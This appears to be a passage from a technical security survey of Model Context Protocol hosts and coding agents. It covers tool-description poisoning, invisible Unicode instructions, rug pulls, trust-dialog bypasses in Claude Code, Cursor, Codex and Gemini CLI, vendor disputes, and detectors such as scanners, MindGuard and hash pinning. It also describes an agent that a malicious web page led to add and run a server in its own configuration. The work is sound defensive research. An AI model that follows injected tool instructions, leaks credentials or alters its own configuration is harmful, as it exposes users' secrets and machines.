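According to JFrog, this was the first case in which connecting to an untrusted remote server gave an attacker full code execution on the user's machine in a realistic setting. Unlike the launch of a local server, this was an ordinary programming error, and a client can prevent it by accepting only web addresses for sign-in pages and opening them without a shell. Several hosts can now connect to remote servers directly, so they do not need mcp-remote, but each host then needs its own secure sign-in code.

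### Icons and schema references

A tool list can also make the host contact other machines. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets servers supply icons for themselves and their tools, either as image data or as a web address. If the icon is given as an address, a host that displays it has to fetch the image from there.

Whoever runs the server at that address learns from such a request that somebody is looking at the listing, and from which network. This is a small loss of privacy, but the risk is greater if the host runs inside a company's network, because the address may point to an internal service that the host can reach but the attacker can't.

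The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced icons required clients to ensure that icon URLs were on the same domain as the client or server. The protocol wording in the official Kotlin SDK only recommends this, and it also allows other domains that the client trusts.

Icons can carry code as well. The 2025 specification requires clients that show icons to support PNG and JPEG, and recommends that they also support SVG, a format that can contain scripts. Belt points out in *MCP SVG Icon Injection* that the specification requires clients to reject addresses that consist of JavaScript code but lets them decide whether to clean SVG files before showing them. If a client copies the SVG code straight into its own window, a script in the icon runs as soon as the user connects to the server.

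Belt demonstrated this with two clients he had built for the purpose. In one, a desktop program with insecure settings, the icon ran a command on the computer. He also connected his malicious server to Cursor, which blocked the script. Anthropic closed his report as informative. It replied that the specification leaves the choice open on purpose, because some clients run in environments where they trust every server, and that Cursor's behaviour showed the arrangement working.

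The only established product in Belt's tests was safe, so his results are a warning to people who write small clients rather than evidence of a widespread vulnerability. Still, the optional rule has no obvious benefit. Belt's remedy is to display the icon as an ordinary image, in which browsers don't run scripts. This takes a few lines of code and wouldn't change how a trusted server's icon looks.

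Schemas can cause requests too. A JSON schema can use `$ref` to refer to a definition elsewhere. The definition is often in the same document, but the reference can also be a URL or a file path. Software that resolves every reference automatically will fetch any URL or file the schema's author specifies.

FrontMCP, a framework for building MCP software, has a library that reads descriptions of web services in the OpenAPI format. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-39885*, versions of the library before 2.3.0 followed references to internal network addresses and local files while initializing. An attacker who supplied the description could read files or reach cloud services that issue access keys. The references were in an OpenAPI document, not an MCP tool list, but a host that resolved references in tool schemas with as few restrictions would have the same problem.

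The July 2026 revision makes the question more pressing, because tool schemas may now use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the same amendment added requirements for resolving references. It also limited the computing resources that a client spends on schemas built by combining others, since even a small one can take a lot of work to check. A host is safest if it resolves references within the schema and rejects any tool whose schema points elsewhere.

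### Reading a manifest without running anything

A host can read a static manifest, which contains only data, instead of starting a server or importing a plugin. It can then show the user what is available and run code only after the user chooses something.

OpenClaw's plugin commands support both methods. The program keeps a registry on disk, which it can rebuild from manifests and package files without loading any plugin. The plain `inspect` command reads this registry. With the `--runtime` option, which OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* still lists, the command imports the plugin and shows the tools that the plugin actually registered. In Snyk's scanner, by contrast, the `inspect` command starts the servers.

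Microsoft's scanner also starts local servers by default but has a static mode, which Microsoft recommends for downloaded configurations and proposed code changes. In this mode, the scanner checks launch commands, server addresses, and any tool definitions in the configuration. A typical Claude Desktop configuration contains only launch commands, so the static scan can flag a suspicious command but will usually find no tool descriptions to check.

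Registries only partly help users get a server's tool list without running the server. Many link to code hosted elsewhere, so users have to extract the list from the source, which Kraishan's scanner failed to do for most repositories.

The MCP project is working on a standard file for remote servers. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* describes how a server's operator would publish this file at a predictable web address, with enough information for a client to find the server and connect to it. The working group responsible for the cards also has to settle how clients locate them. The format is still experimental, and Tiwari (2026), in *MCP Server Cards*, reported in September that the proposal was still open and the file's location was still changing.

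Even if every operator adopted server cards, they would do little to stop code from running when tools are listed, because they describe remote servers, whose code doesn't run on the user's machine. Hosts need to be able to read about local servers and plugins without starting them, so the packages for these have to include a manifest.

Any static manifest may fail to match its program. The tide server's manifest might list only `tide_times`, while the program, once started, offers a second tool or a different description of the first. This can happen without dishonesty, since an author may forget to update the file, and a single fixed list can't describe a server that shows different tools to different users.

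A host can catch some mismatches by comparing the manifest with the tool list that the running server returns. It could refuse any tool that is missing from the manifest or whose description differs. But by then the server's code has already run, and the comparison checks only the tool list. A server that copies the user's files at startup and then returns a list that matches the manifest would pass.

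A manifest therefore helps a user decide whether to run a program without first running all the candidates, but it doesn't show that the chosen program is safe. The host must read the manifest without fetching the addresses in it, or it will have the same flaw as FrontMCP.

### Campaigns that ran code when a project opened

Criminals already exploit code that runs when a developer opens a project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes Contagious Interview, a campaign Microsoft investigated, in which fake recruiters persuaded software developers to copy a project and mark it as trusted. Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project's files. The request was plausible because real employers also give applicants code to work on.

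The other case involved three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The packages added a hook to Claude Code. A hook is a command that the agent runs at a set point, in this case the start of a session. This hook ran each time the developer reopened an affected project, so a single installation gave the attackers repeated access.

Neither campaign relied on listing tools. Contagious Interview used an editor feature that predates AI agents, and the npm packages used a feature meant for automating routine work. The attacks described above on launch commands, OpenClaw plugins and mcp-remote come from researchers' tests and reports. But an attacker who can get a developer to open a folder could just as easily put the code in an MCP configuration. Datadog did this in a test with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which started the configured server as soon as the trusted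 project opened.

Projects are hard to check by hand because such code can be in many places. Datadog's list includes hooks, skills, MCP configurations, editor tasks, environment variables and ordinary program files. Datadog published a search command that looks for many of these, but warns that a clean result proves little, since a harmless-looking setting can point to another file. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or access keys.

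## What a user's approval covers

The developers in the Contagious Interview campaign had marked the malicious project as trusted before its code ran. In most of the other attacks described so far, the user had also agreed to something, such as connecting a server or opening a folder. Vendors often cite that agreement when they reject a security report. But an approval protects the user only if three conditions hold:

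- The user sees what the model will read and what the host will run.
- Neither changes after the user approves it.
- The user knows what the approval permits.

These conditions apply to approving a server or a project folder. Approving single tool calls is a separate and later decision.

### Text the user doesn't see

Hosts often show the user less than the model reads. Cursor's confirmation dialog hid the stolen key in the arithmetic demonstration, and a short dialog can also leave out an attack. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a test server with a tool that supposedly validates the user's session. The tool's name and description are harmless, but the description of its only input contains a request for the whole conversation, including any passwords and keys. A dialog that shows only the tool's name and description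 would omit that request.

A user can approve a launch command without seeing all of it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report on coding agents, mentions an attack in which a link opens Cursor's dialog for installing a server. The command is so long that the harmful part scrolls out of view.

Even if an approval dialog displays a tool's full description, the user may not see all of it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that are invisible in ordinary fonts. An attacker can use them to write an instruction after a short, accurate description. The host passes the full text to the model, but the user sees only the accurate part.

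Rashidi tested eight ways of attacking through tool metadata and error messages, using a real MCP client and server. In all eight, the attacker's material reached the point where a host would give it to the model. The approval view showed all of this material except the invisible text. The results were the same with servers built on three Python libraries.

However, the approval view in this test was a small program that removes invisible characters. No person took part, and Rashidi didn't test any product's dialogs. The result therefore depends on his argument that common fonts don't draw these characters. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show how many hosts already handle them. The test also included no model, so it measured whether the text arrives, not whether a model follows it.

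Shaikh and Montaruli measured whether models followed instructions, and invisible ones never worked in their 209 tests. But they tried only one invisible text, and it used a different group of invisible characters from Rashidi's. A model might ignore one group but read the other.

Invisible text is thus a proven way to deceive a reviewer, but it hasn't yet been shown to control a current model. A host can still defend against it easily, in ways that would affect few legitimate tool descriptions. Rashidi suggests showing a visible mark for every character that the font can't draw, as web browsers do, or refusing to display the metadata until the host has cleaned it.

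Even displaying all the text would not make it practical to review, because the definitions in a large collection of tools can be as long as a novel. Users also approve servers one at a time, so they could inspect a mail server without seeing the text about sending mail in another server's description. Full display mainly helps professional reviewers, and it gives investigators a record of what the user could have known.

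### Changes after approval

A rug pull is a change to a tool's metadata or behaviour after the user has approved it. In August 2025, the security firm Check Point disclosed a flaw in Cursor, known as MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), that made rug pulls possible. When a user approved a server defined in a shared project, Cursor tied the approval to the server's name rather than to the command that starts it. An attacker with access to the project could get a harmless command approved, then replace it with a harmful one under the same name.

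According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Cursor released a fix thirteen days after learning of the flaw, which has a severity rating of 7.2 out of 10. Cursor now asks for approval again when the configuration changes. The update that made postmark-mcp copy its users' emails was also a rug pull, although the tool's description stayed the same.

Remote servers make rug pulls easy. To change a local server, an attacker usually has to publish a new version of a package and wait for the user's machine to fetch it, which leaves a copy that others can examine. The operator of a remote server can edit a description directly, and every host that requests the tool list afterwards receives the new text. The operator could poison a description for an hour and then restore it. Unless a host had kept the poisoned version, nobody could later prove what it contained.

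Rashidi demonstrated the change with a test server that offered a tool for listing the files in a folder. The tool's description was harmless the first time the client requested the tool list. The second time, it also included instructions for the model to read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. The tool's name hadn't changed, and MCP didn't require the client to get the user's approval again.

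An MCP server can notify a client that its tools have changed, but the notification doesn't describe the changes, and a malicious server can choose not to send it. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code receives a notification in an interactive session, it fetches the new tool list so the user doesn't have to reconnect the server. This is convenient when the update is honest, but it can also replace the text that the user approved.

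Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve of their set-ups request the tool list at most once per session, which prevents most changes mid-conversation. But none compares the new list with the previous session's, so a rug pull between sessions would go unnoticed. The usual remedy is pinning, in which the host stores a hash of what the user approved and flags any difference.

### Trust in a folder that keeps changing

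Project trust has the same weakness. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents keep trusting a project after its configuration changes. The attack takes four steps.

1. A user opens a project with harmless configuration and trusts it.
2. An attacker changes the command that starts one of the project's MCP servers, perhaps through a colleague's stolen account.
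3. The user downloads the latest version of the project, as developers do every day.
4. The user opens the agent, which runs the new command without asking.

The attack worked in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, Mindgard found nine other kinds of project content that could change in this way. Some could run commands, and others could leak data or inject instructions. Codex let a project's configuration influence the agent's sandbox and its rules for asking permission. Gemini CLI listed a project's servers when the user first trusted the folder, but didn't ask again when they changed.

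All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on code review to catch malicious changes. OpenAI also said the user had already trusted the project. It added that frequent prompts would tire users into approving everything, especially if several programs each asked about the same change. Google called the behaviour intended.

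OpenAI's concern about fatigue is reasonable, but it depends on how often prompts would appear. Mindgard argues that projects rarely change their server and hook settings, so most users would see no prompt in an ordinary week. It gives no counts to support this, though the claim is plausible for settings that teams write once. Mindgard's objection to relying on code review is stronger. A reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a configuration file among forty changed files, especially without knowing that the word starts a program.

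Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a harder case for the vendors. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts their own folder. Months later, a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch (a parallel version of the project) to review it with Claude Code. The branch contains a new MCP configuration with a command that Claude Code runs as soon as the maintainer opens it, even if they haven't signed in.

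Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was working as designed. Trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. The prompt isn't meant to prevent malicious changes to a project that the user already trusts. Anthropic compared the prompt to Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code, which also doesn't ask again when the contents change.

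The comparison is accurate but leaves out a second check. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Mindgard quotes, Visual Studio Code users must also confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it or change its configuration. The maintainer in Immersive Labs' test was not asked separately about the server.

Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for a project's servers in interactive sessions. This doesn't match what Immersive Labs reported in August. Anthropic may have changed the product in between, or something in the test may have bypassed the prompt.

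Immersive Labs and Mindgard propose nearly the same remedy, in which the agent would store hashes of the files that can start programs, check them at each launch, and ask for approval again if one had changed. Mindgard would also show the old and new versions and who made the change. According to Mindgard, Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI would mainly have to use it to cancel old approvals. Anthropic's security page says that Claude Code already forgets an approval at the end of the session if the user started it in their home folder.

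### Code that ran before the user answered

A trust prompt cannot protect users from anything the program does before they answer it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe how they found this problem in Claude Code while working at Check Point.

In July 2025, researchers first put a hook in a project's settings and opened the project in Claude Code. The trust dialog warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before the hook ran. Instead, it ran as soon as they accepted the dialog. Anthropic then introduced a clearer dialog, which warned that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run.

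Donenfeld and Vanunu next looked for a way around the new warning. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that team members don't each have to approve them. A project could include these settings itself. When the researchers opened such a project, Claude Code started the server at once. The server's command opened the computer's calculator on top of the trust dialog, which the researchers had not yet answered.

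They reported this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it by 22 September so that servers can't start before the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain.

The researchers' third finding was that a project could expose the user's API key without running a command. The project could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code sent several, each containing the key, before the user answered the dialog. The key identifies the account to be billed, and an attacker who had it could also read files that the user's team had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in December by holding back all requests until the user trusts the folder.

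Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes further ways around the trust dialog. Claude Code ran Git, the program that tracks versions of a project, to gather information before showing the dialog. Git reads the project's own configuration, which can name other programs for Git to run. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running one of the Git commands before the dialog, but Nizry found that another could also be made to start an attacker's program. Two kinds of project setting, including hooks, had the same effect. Claude Code version 2.0.71 fixed all these problems in December 2025.

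Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had fixed similar Git flaws several years earlier. Fixing one command or setting at a time evidently leaves others vulnerable. An agent is safer if it does nothing with a project's files until the user has answered, even if that makes it start more slowly.

### Code that ran after a vague question

Vendors and researchers agree that code must not run before the user answers the trust prompt, but they disagree about what a "yes" permits. Adversa AI tested four coding agents in 2026 and found that all of them could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. In each dialog, the option to trust was already selected, so the user only had to press Enter to accept.

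| Agent | Does the dialog warn about MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

According to Adversa AI, Claude Code versions before 2.1 warned that a project's MCP configuration could execute code and offered to open the project with its servers turned off. The newer, less informative dialog asks whether the user created or trusts the project and says Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But a local server isn't confined to the project's folder.

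The attack used the same advance approvals as CVE-2025-59536, but these now took effect only after the user answered the dialog. Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report, saying that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the whole project configuration, so only code that runs before then crosses a security boundary.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can put the boundary there, but objects that users can't tell from the dialog what they are approving. It also considers the warnings inconsistent. Claude Code displays a separate red warning, with "No, exit" already selected, if a project tries to turn off permission prompts for Claude's own tools. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own servers, although a server runs immediately and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

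Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. This explains how the difference arose, but it doesn't show that users need less information about the server. Adversa AI has the better argument, because a developer could reasonably take "trust this folder" to mean that the code in it is safe to edit, without expecting a program to start.

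The separate server prompt in Anthropic's November documentation would help, but files in the project may still be able to supply the approval. Claude Code ignores approvals stored in a repository until the user trusts the folder, and can use them after that. Adversa AI recommends accepting such approvals only from places the project can't control, such as the user's own settings.

Datadog Security Labs showed in August 2026 that a list of servers and hooks would still be incomplete, because a Claude Code project can also set environment variables, including `PATH`. Datadog put a program named `git` in a project and set `PATH` so that the system searched that program's folder first. When Claude Code tried to run the real Git at startup, it ran Datadog's program instead. The program recorded the event and passed the request to the real Git, so Claude Code continued normally. The user had trusted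 the project but had received no warning about this program.

### Codex's second question

Codex asks about hooks separately from project trust. Since version 0.122.0, it hasn't loaded hooks from projects the user doesn't trust. Version 0.129.0 began storing a hash of each hook's exact definition and skipping the hook until the user reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a review screen at startup. Hooks that an organization's administrators manage centrally are exempt.

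This approval comes closest, of those described here, to meeting all three conditions. The user sees the command, learns that it will run, and is asked again if it changes. OpenAI had warned Mindgard about tiring users with such questions, but it evidently considers that risk acceptable for hooks.

Codex's review covers only a hook's definition. If the definition runs a script in the project, an attacker can rewrite the script without changing the definition, so the hash will still match. The review also didn't cover MCP servers, which is why the one in Datadog's test started without a second approval prompt. A complete check would have to include every file an approved command loads, which is difficult when programs can load other programs.

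### Is running the command a flaw?

The dispute extends beyond trust dialogs. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that MCP's official developer kits have a design flaw because they run any command supplied as the launch command for a local server, even if the command doesn't start a server.

OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and cites 150 million downloads of the affected software. The download figure is a poor measure of risk, because many programs that use the software may only start a server chosen by their developer. The company draws the same distinction in its technical account, describing a command written by the developer as the intended use and a command taken from user input as bad practice.

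OX Security ran commands on six public platforms, including Letta, a service for building agents. Letta's web page let customers connect only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted local ones. The researchers altered a request to specify a local server, and Letta's computers ran their command. They also found 915 copies of LangFlow, a program for building AI workflows, exposed on the internet. LangFlow's settings let anyone configure a server without logging in.

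Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the company as saying that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for using them safely. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that the project's kit doesn't try to protect the client from a malicious local server, because the server can already execute code once somebody has run it.

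OX Security answers that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, since most aren't security engineers. It proposes that developers define a list of permitted commands for users to choose from, or that the kit require a setting that openly marks arbitrary commands as dangerous.

Anthropic is right that a kit for starting local programs has to start programs, and the kit can't distinguish its developer's commands from a stranger's. But Anthropic's statement about user permission doesn't fit the platforms. On Letta, the attacker sent the command, and nobody responsible for the computer had approved it.

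It doesn't fit Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, very well either. In OX Security's test, a malicious web page led the agent to add a server to its own configuration. Windsurf didn't show the user what would change, and it ran the new command without further interaction.

A warning in the kit would have alerted some of these developers with little effort, so OX Security's proposal deserved more than a refusal. But the proposal would not have helped with TrustFall, because a coding agent that supports local servers would have to turn the dangerous setting on, and the attack would still work.

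A list of permitted programs would not be enough either, because it does not restrict their arguments. Flowise, another program for building agents, had such a list, and OX Security got around it through the arguments of an allowed command. A safe list would have to specify complete commands that the developer has examined.

### Five reports, five refusals

Responsibility is also at issue in the replies to Shaikh and Montaruli's five rejected reports.

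| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Unverified tool information | The library should pass on information exactly as it receives it |
| LangChain | Inputs that skip the check against a tool's schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, which the documentation describes as trusted |
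| MCP developer kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls; an attacker controls any change notice |
| deepset Haystack | Tool poisoning | A server is trusted configuration, and users should vet it |

LangChain's first answer makes sense for a library that relays text, since editing descriptions could break legitimate tools. Its second answer is harder to defend, because checking inputs against a schema doesn't alter a description, and such a check in Cursor stopped one of Kosman's attacks.

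A host could compare a tool's old and new descriptions itself instead of relying on a warning, which, as the maintainers of the MCP kit rightly point out, is worthless if the attacker sends it. Reviewing calls is also a weak defence when the only sign of an attack is an unfamiliar email address, as in the shadowing example.

Microsoft's and deepset's replies assume that users have vetted a server before connecting it. Installing a stranger's server lets that stranger supply the tools, and users often don't examine them. deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation, the only concession among the five replies.

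Each answer is defensible for one piece of software, but together they leave the user and the model as the main defences. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection. A developer who relies on the model for protection could lose it when the provider updates the model.

### Developers, ordinary users and build systems

Anthropic's position makes sense for developers who open their own projects. They can read the configuration, and they probably run the project's build scripts, which could do as much damage as an MCP server. A second prompt each time they opened the project would annoy them and give them no new information.

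It works less well when the same developer reviews a stranger's branch. Anthropic recommends code review as the protection against malicious changes, but in Immersive Labs' test the attack ran when the maintainer opened Claude Code to begin the review. The maintainer could have read the changes on a website first, but an agent that people use to review code should be safe to open for that purpose. Asking for approval again when a launch command changes would rarely interrupt developers, and would do so at the right moment.

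Many ordinary users of chat programs can't read a launch command, and they have no practical way to do the vetting of servers that deepset suggests. A directory helps only partly. Anthropic reviews servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says that it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. OX Security reports that it got a malicious test entry into 9 of the 11 registries it tried.

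For these users, approval can show that they want a service, such as tide tables or email, but not that the software is safe. The companies that run hosts and directories have more information and more skilled staff than their users, so OX Security is right to want safer defaults from them.

Many software teams run an agent automatically whenever somebody proposes a change, for example to review the code, so no user is present to approve what it loads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can't show its approval prompt in unattended runs, so it loads the project's servers without approval. Google's *Trusted Folders* likewise notes that Gemini CLI can't display its trust dialog in such environments.

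Adversa AI tested the consequences on its own project, using Anthropic's official GitHub add-on for running Claude Code. The add-on enables a project's MCP servers automatically, so the attack needed only a server configuration in a proposed change. Seconds after the automated job began, the server sent the job's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an address the researchers controlled. In a real project, those variables might include keys for publishing software or managing cloud services.

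Permission from the person who set up the job does not cover this case, because they agreed to run an agent on proposed changes, not to run every program that a stranger might add. They still share the responsibility, because Anthropic documents the behaviour and lets users prevent it by excluding the project's settings or loading only the servers named in the command that starts Claude Code.

Those restrictions would make better defaults for unattended runs. They would protect teams that had never considered the risk, and a team that needs a project's server could still name it explicitly. Until the defaults change, Adversa AI advises running Claude Code unattended only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and keeping production passwords and keys away from the machines that run it.

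## Checking descriptions before the model reads them

An unattended agent has nobody to question a suspicious description, and many users who are present can't judge one. Software can check the text before the host gives it to the model. Such a check can answer four different questions:

- Does the text look malicious?
- Has it changed since somebody approved it?
- Who published it?
- Does it match what the code does?

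A tool can pass some of these checks and fail others. The postmark-mcp update, for example, secretly copied users' emails but kept its harmless description, so only comparing the description with the code could have exposed the copying.

### Does the text look malicious?

The simplest scanners search descriptions for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three rules. It flags descriptions that contain an instruction pattern, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address. It also flags descriptions longer than 500 characters and those containing text encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of writing data as letters and digits.

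They ran the scanner on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on their 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
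| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The instruction rule made every detection. The encoding rule found nothing because the encoded attacks used ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the text still consists of ordinary letters. Some of the 25 scenarios that went undetected put the instruction outside the description, such as in a tool's results. Others worded it as a policy, wrote it in another language, built it around a file path or hid it in invisible characters. The parameter-binding scenario, which had worked on the models more often than any other type of attack, also went undetected.

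Six of the nine false alarms came from honest descriptions that name another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for text files. A host could avoid these by flagging only references to other servers' tools, but it would then miss a malicious server that directs the model from one of its own tools to another.

A widely available scanner did worse in a different test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's mcp-scanner offline, with all ten of its rule sets, on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9 percent of the attacks and 16.3 percent of the sessions that counted as negative, so its alerts could not help a reviewer tell the two apart.

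The test put the scanner at a disadvantage because some of the attacks changed only the server's code. Some negative sessions were also labelled "dormant" or "latent", so a few of the false alarms may have correctly flagged malicious text that had no effect. But the scanner also missed injections that were merely paraphrased, which is a real weakness of fixed rules.

Cisco's product can also ask a language model to judge descriptions. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested this approach as a way to find flaws in servers' code. The model flagged 32 of 130 sound servers because it mistook descriptions of powerful but legitimate functions for signs of danger. It also missed 95 of 130 flawed servers, which is unsurprising, since a description rarely reveals a coding mistake.

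A scanner also has to obtain the descriptions it checks. According to Invariant Labs' *Scanning with mcp-scan scan*, the company's scanner finds the user's configuration files, connects to the servers listed there and fetches their descriptions. Connecting to a local server means starting it, which is how Snyk's scanner came to run untrusted commands. Invariant Labs' scanner sends tool names and descriptions to the company for analysis. A local-only mode avoids the company's service, but it is less accurate and needs an OpenAI key.

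The scan runs only when the user asks for it, so a remote server could show the scanner a clean description and later give the host a poisoned one. If the host scans every tool list it receives just before passing it to the model, the server can't swap the description after the scan.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose that 1 description in 1,000 is poisoned. This is close to the upper limit that follows from Kraishan's survey of the official registry. Of 100,000 descriptions, 100 would be poisoned, and a scanner with Shaikh and Montaruli's detection rate of 44.4 percent would flag 44 of them. With their false-alarm rate of 7.2 percent, it would also flag about 7,190 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

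(0.444 × 0.001) / (0.444 × 0.001 + 0.072 × 0.999) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. A reviewer would read some 160 false alarms for each real one, and 56 poisoned descriptions would still get through. The calculation is only an illustration because the two rates use different units. The detection rate is a share of scenarios, some of which contain several descriptions, while the false-alarm rate is a share of single descriptions.

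An alert raises the probability of poisoning sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. That can help a registry decide what its staff should read first, but it doesn't justify blocking a tool automatically. Users would mostly find the alerts a nuisance, since somebody who connected 50 legitimate tools would get three or four warnings on average and would soon learn to dismiss them.

At the same detection rate, half the alerts would be real only if the scanner flagged no more than about 1 in 2,250 harmless descriptions. A test on 125 harmless descriptions is far too small to show that a scanner is that accurate.

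### Detectors that use a model

A detector based on a language model can recognize a paraphrase that a fixed rule would miss. *TRUSTDESC* describes one such detector, DataSentinel, which joins a test instruction to the suspicious text and gives both to a model. If the model fails to carry out the test instruction, the detector flags the text as having diverted it. This works only if the text contains a competing instruction, so a description that contains only praise for the tool will probably go undetected.

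MCP-Guard, which sits between the host and its servers, combines several detection methods and runs the cheapest first to save money. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, it first applies fixed patterns, then a small trained model that looks for suspicious meaning, and finally a large language model to settle doubtful cases. An attacker can still test descriptions against the detectors before using them. Li and colleagues' automated method did this by lowering the score of any description that a model classed as malicious.

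Defences designed for other forms of prompt injection may not help much either. *Think Twice Before You Act* tested several against descriptions that steer the agent's use of other tools and found that they transferred poorly.

*MindGuard* instead looks for evidence inside the agent's model. As a language model writes each token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight that roughly indicates how much it contributes. Suppose the user asks for a new folder. If the model proposes a call that creates one, most of the weight falls on the user's request and the folder tool's description. If a poisoned description has led it to read a private key instead, a lot of weight falls on the description of a tool that the model isn't calling.

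MindGuard expresses this as a ratio for each uncalled tool:

influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

MindGuard first filters out tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then calculates influence by summing the squared attention weights between two pieces of text. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the tool responsible.

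The researchers tested it on small open models with attacks from MCPTox. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning mode, a strict threshold caught 62 of 68 successful attacks and raised no false alarms in 479 cases with clean descriptions, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A lenient threshold caught all 68 attacks but also flagged 7.5 percent of the clean cases and 38.9 percent of the cases in which the model had ignored a poisoned description.

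MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights. Model providers have this access, as do people who run open models on their own machines, but developers who use a model through an API normally don't. MindGuard is intended mainly for model providers.

It also acts later than a scanner, after the model has read the descriptions but before the host sends the call, so it can't prevent harm that needs no call, such as the insecure code that Trail of Bits suggested a description might lead a model to write. It doesn't judge calls to the poisoned tool itself, so in the arithmetic demonstration it would have had to block the agent's file reads, which came before the call to `add`.

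Honest descriptions that recommend another tool could also cause false alarms in MindGuard, because it treats influence from any uncalled tool as suspicious. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to steer a model without attracting its attention, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved this, and they didn't test an attack designed to do it.

### Has the text changed?

Pinning detects changes to a tool's entry without analyzing what the text means. The host compares each tool's current entry with the one the user approved, in five steps.

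1. It normalizes the entry by writing it in one fixed form, for example with the fields in alphabetical order, so that a harmless reordering doesn't count as a change. It has to keep every character of the text, including invisible ones.
2. It calculates a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does, and an attacker can't in practice write a different text with the same fingerprint.
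3. It stores the hash with the tool's name, the server's identity and the approved text.
4. It repeats the calculation whenever it receives a new tool list and compares the hashes before giving anything to the model.
5. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, it withholds the tool and asks the user again, showing the old and new text side by side.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and schema. A careful host would also hash the title, annotations, output schema and the server's general instructions, since text in any of these may reach the model. It should hash each tool separately, so that adding a new tool doesn't cancel every earlier approval.

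Which changes a comparison detects depends on when it runs and what it compares. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the internet, used a program called Corvus to request each server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool. Corvus reports a rug pull if a tool's name or the hash of its schema differs and the server sent no change notice. This method is sensible for surveying many servers quickly, but a host that copied it would miss a change made the following week and any change the server announced. It would also miss a rewritten description if the hash covered only the input schema.

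Pinning takes little compute because it needs no language model, and every alert corresponds to a real change. But most changes are legitimate, and a hash can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from an attack. A host could scan only the changed passage and show the user the result when it asks about the change. The scanner would then have much less text that could trigger a false alarm.

Pinning does not detect a tool that was poisoned from the start, because the host stores the hash of the poisoned text and checks later sessions against it. A newly connected server can also shadow a pinned mail tool without changing the mail tool's entry. If an attacker changes the code but not the description, as in postmark-mcp, the hashes still match.

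For a local server, the host can narrow this last gap by also pinning the package's code, provided the package doesn't download more code when it runs. The host can't do this for a remote server because it has no code to hash.

### Who published it?

A digital signature lets a host check a description's origin. The publisher signs the tool's definition with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

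*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signed tool definitions to MCP. Each definition would contain the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and any change would require a new version with a new signature. The client would first check the signature and reject the tool if the check failed. If the check passed, the client's next step would depend on the version.

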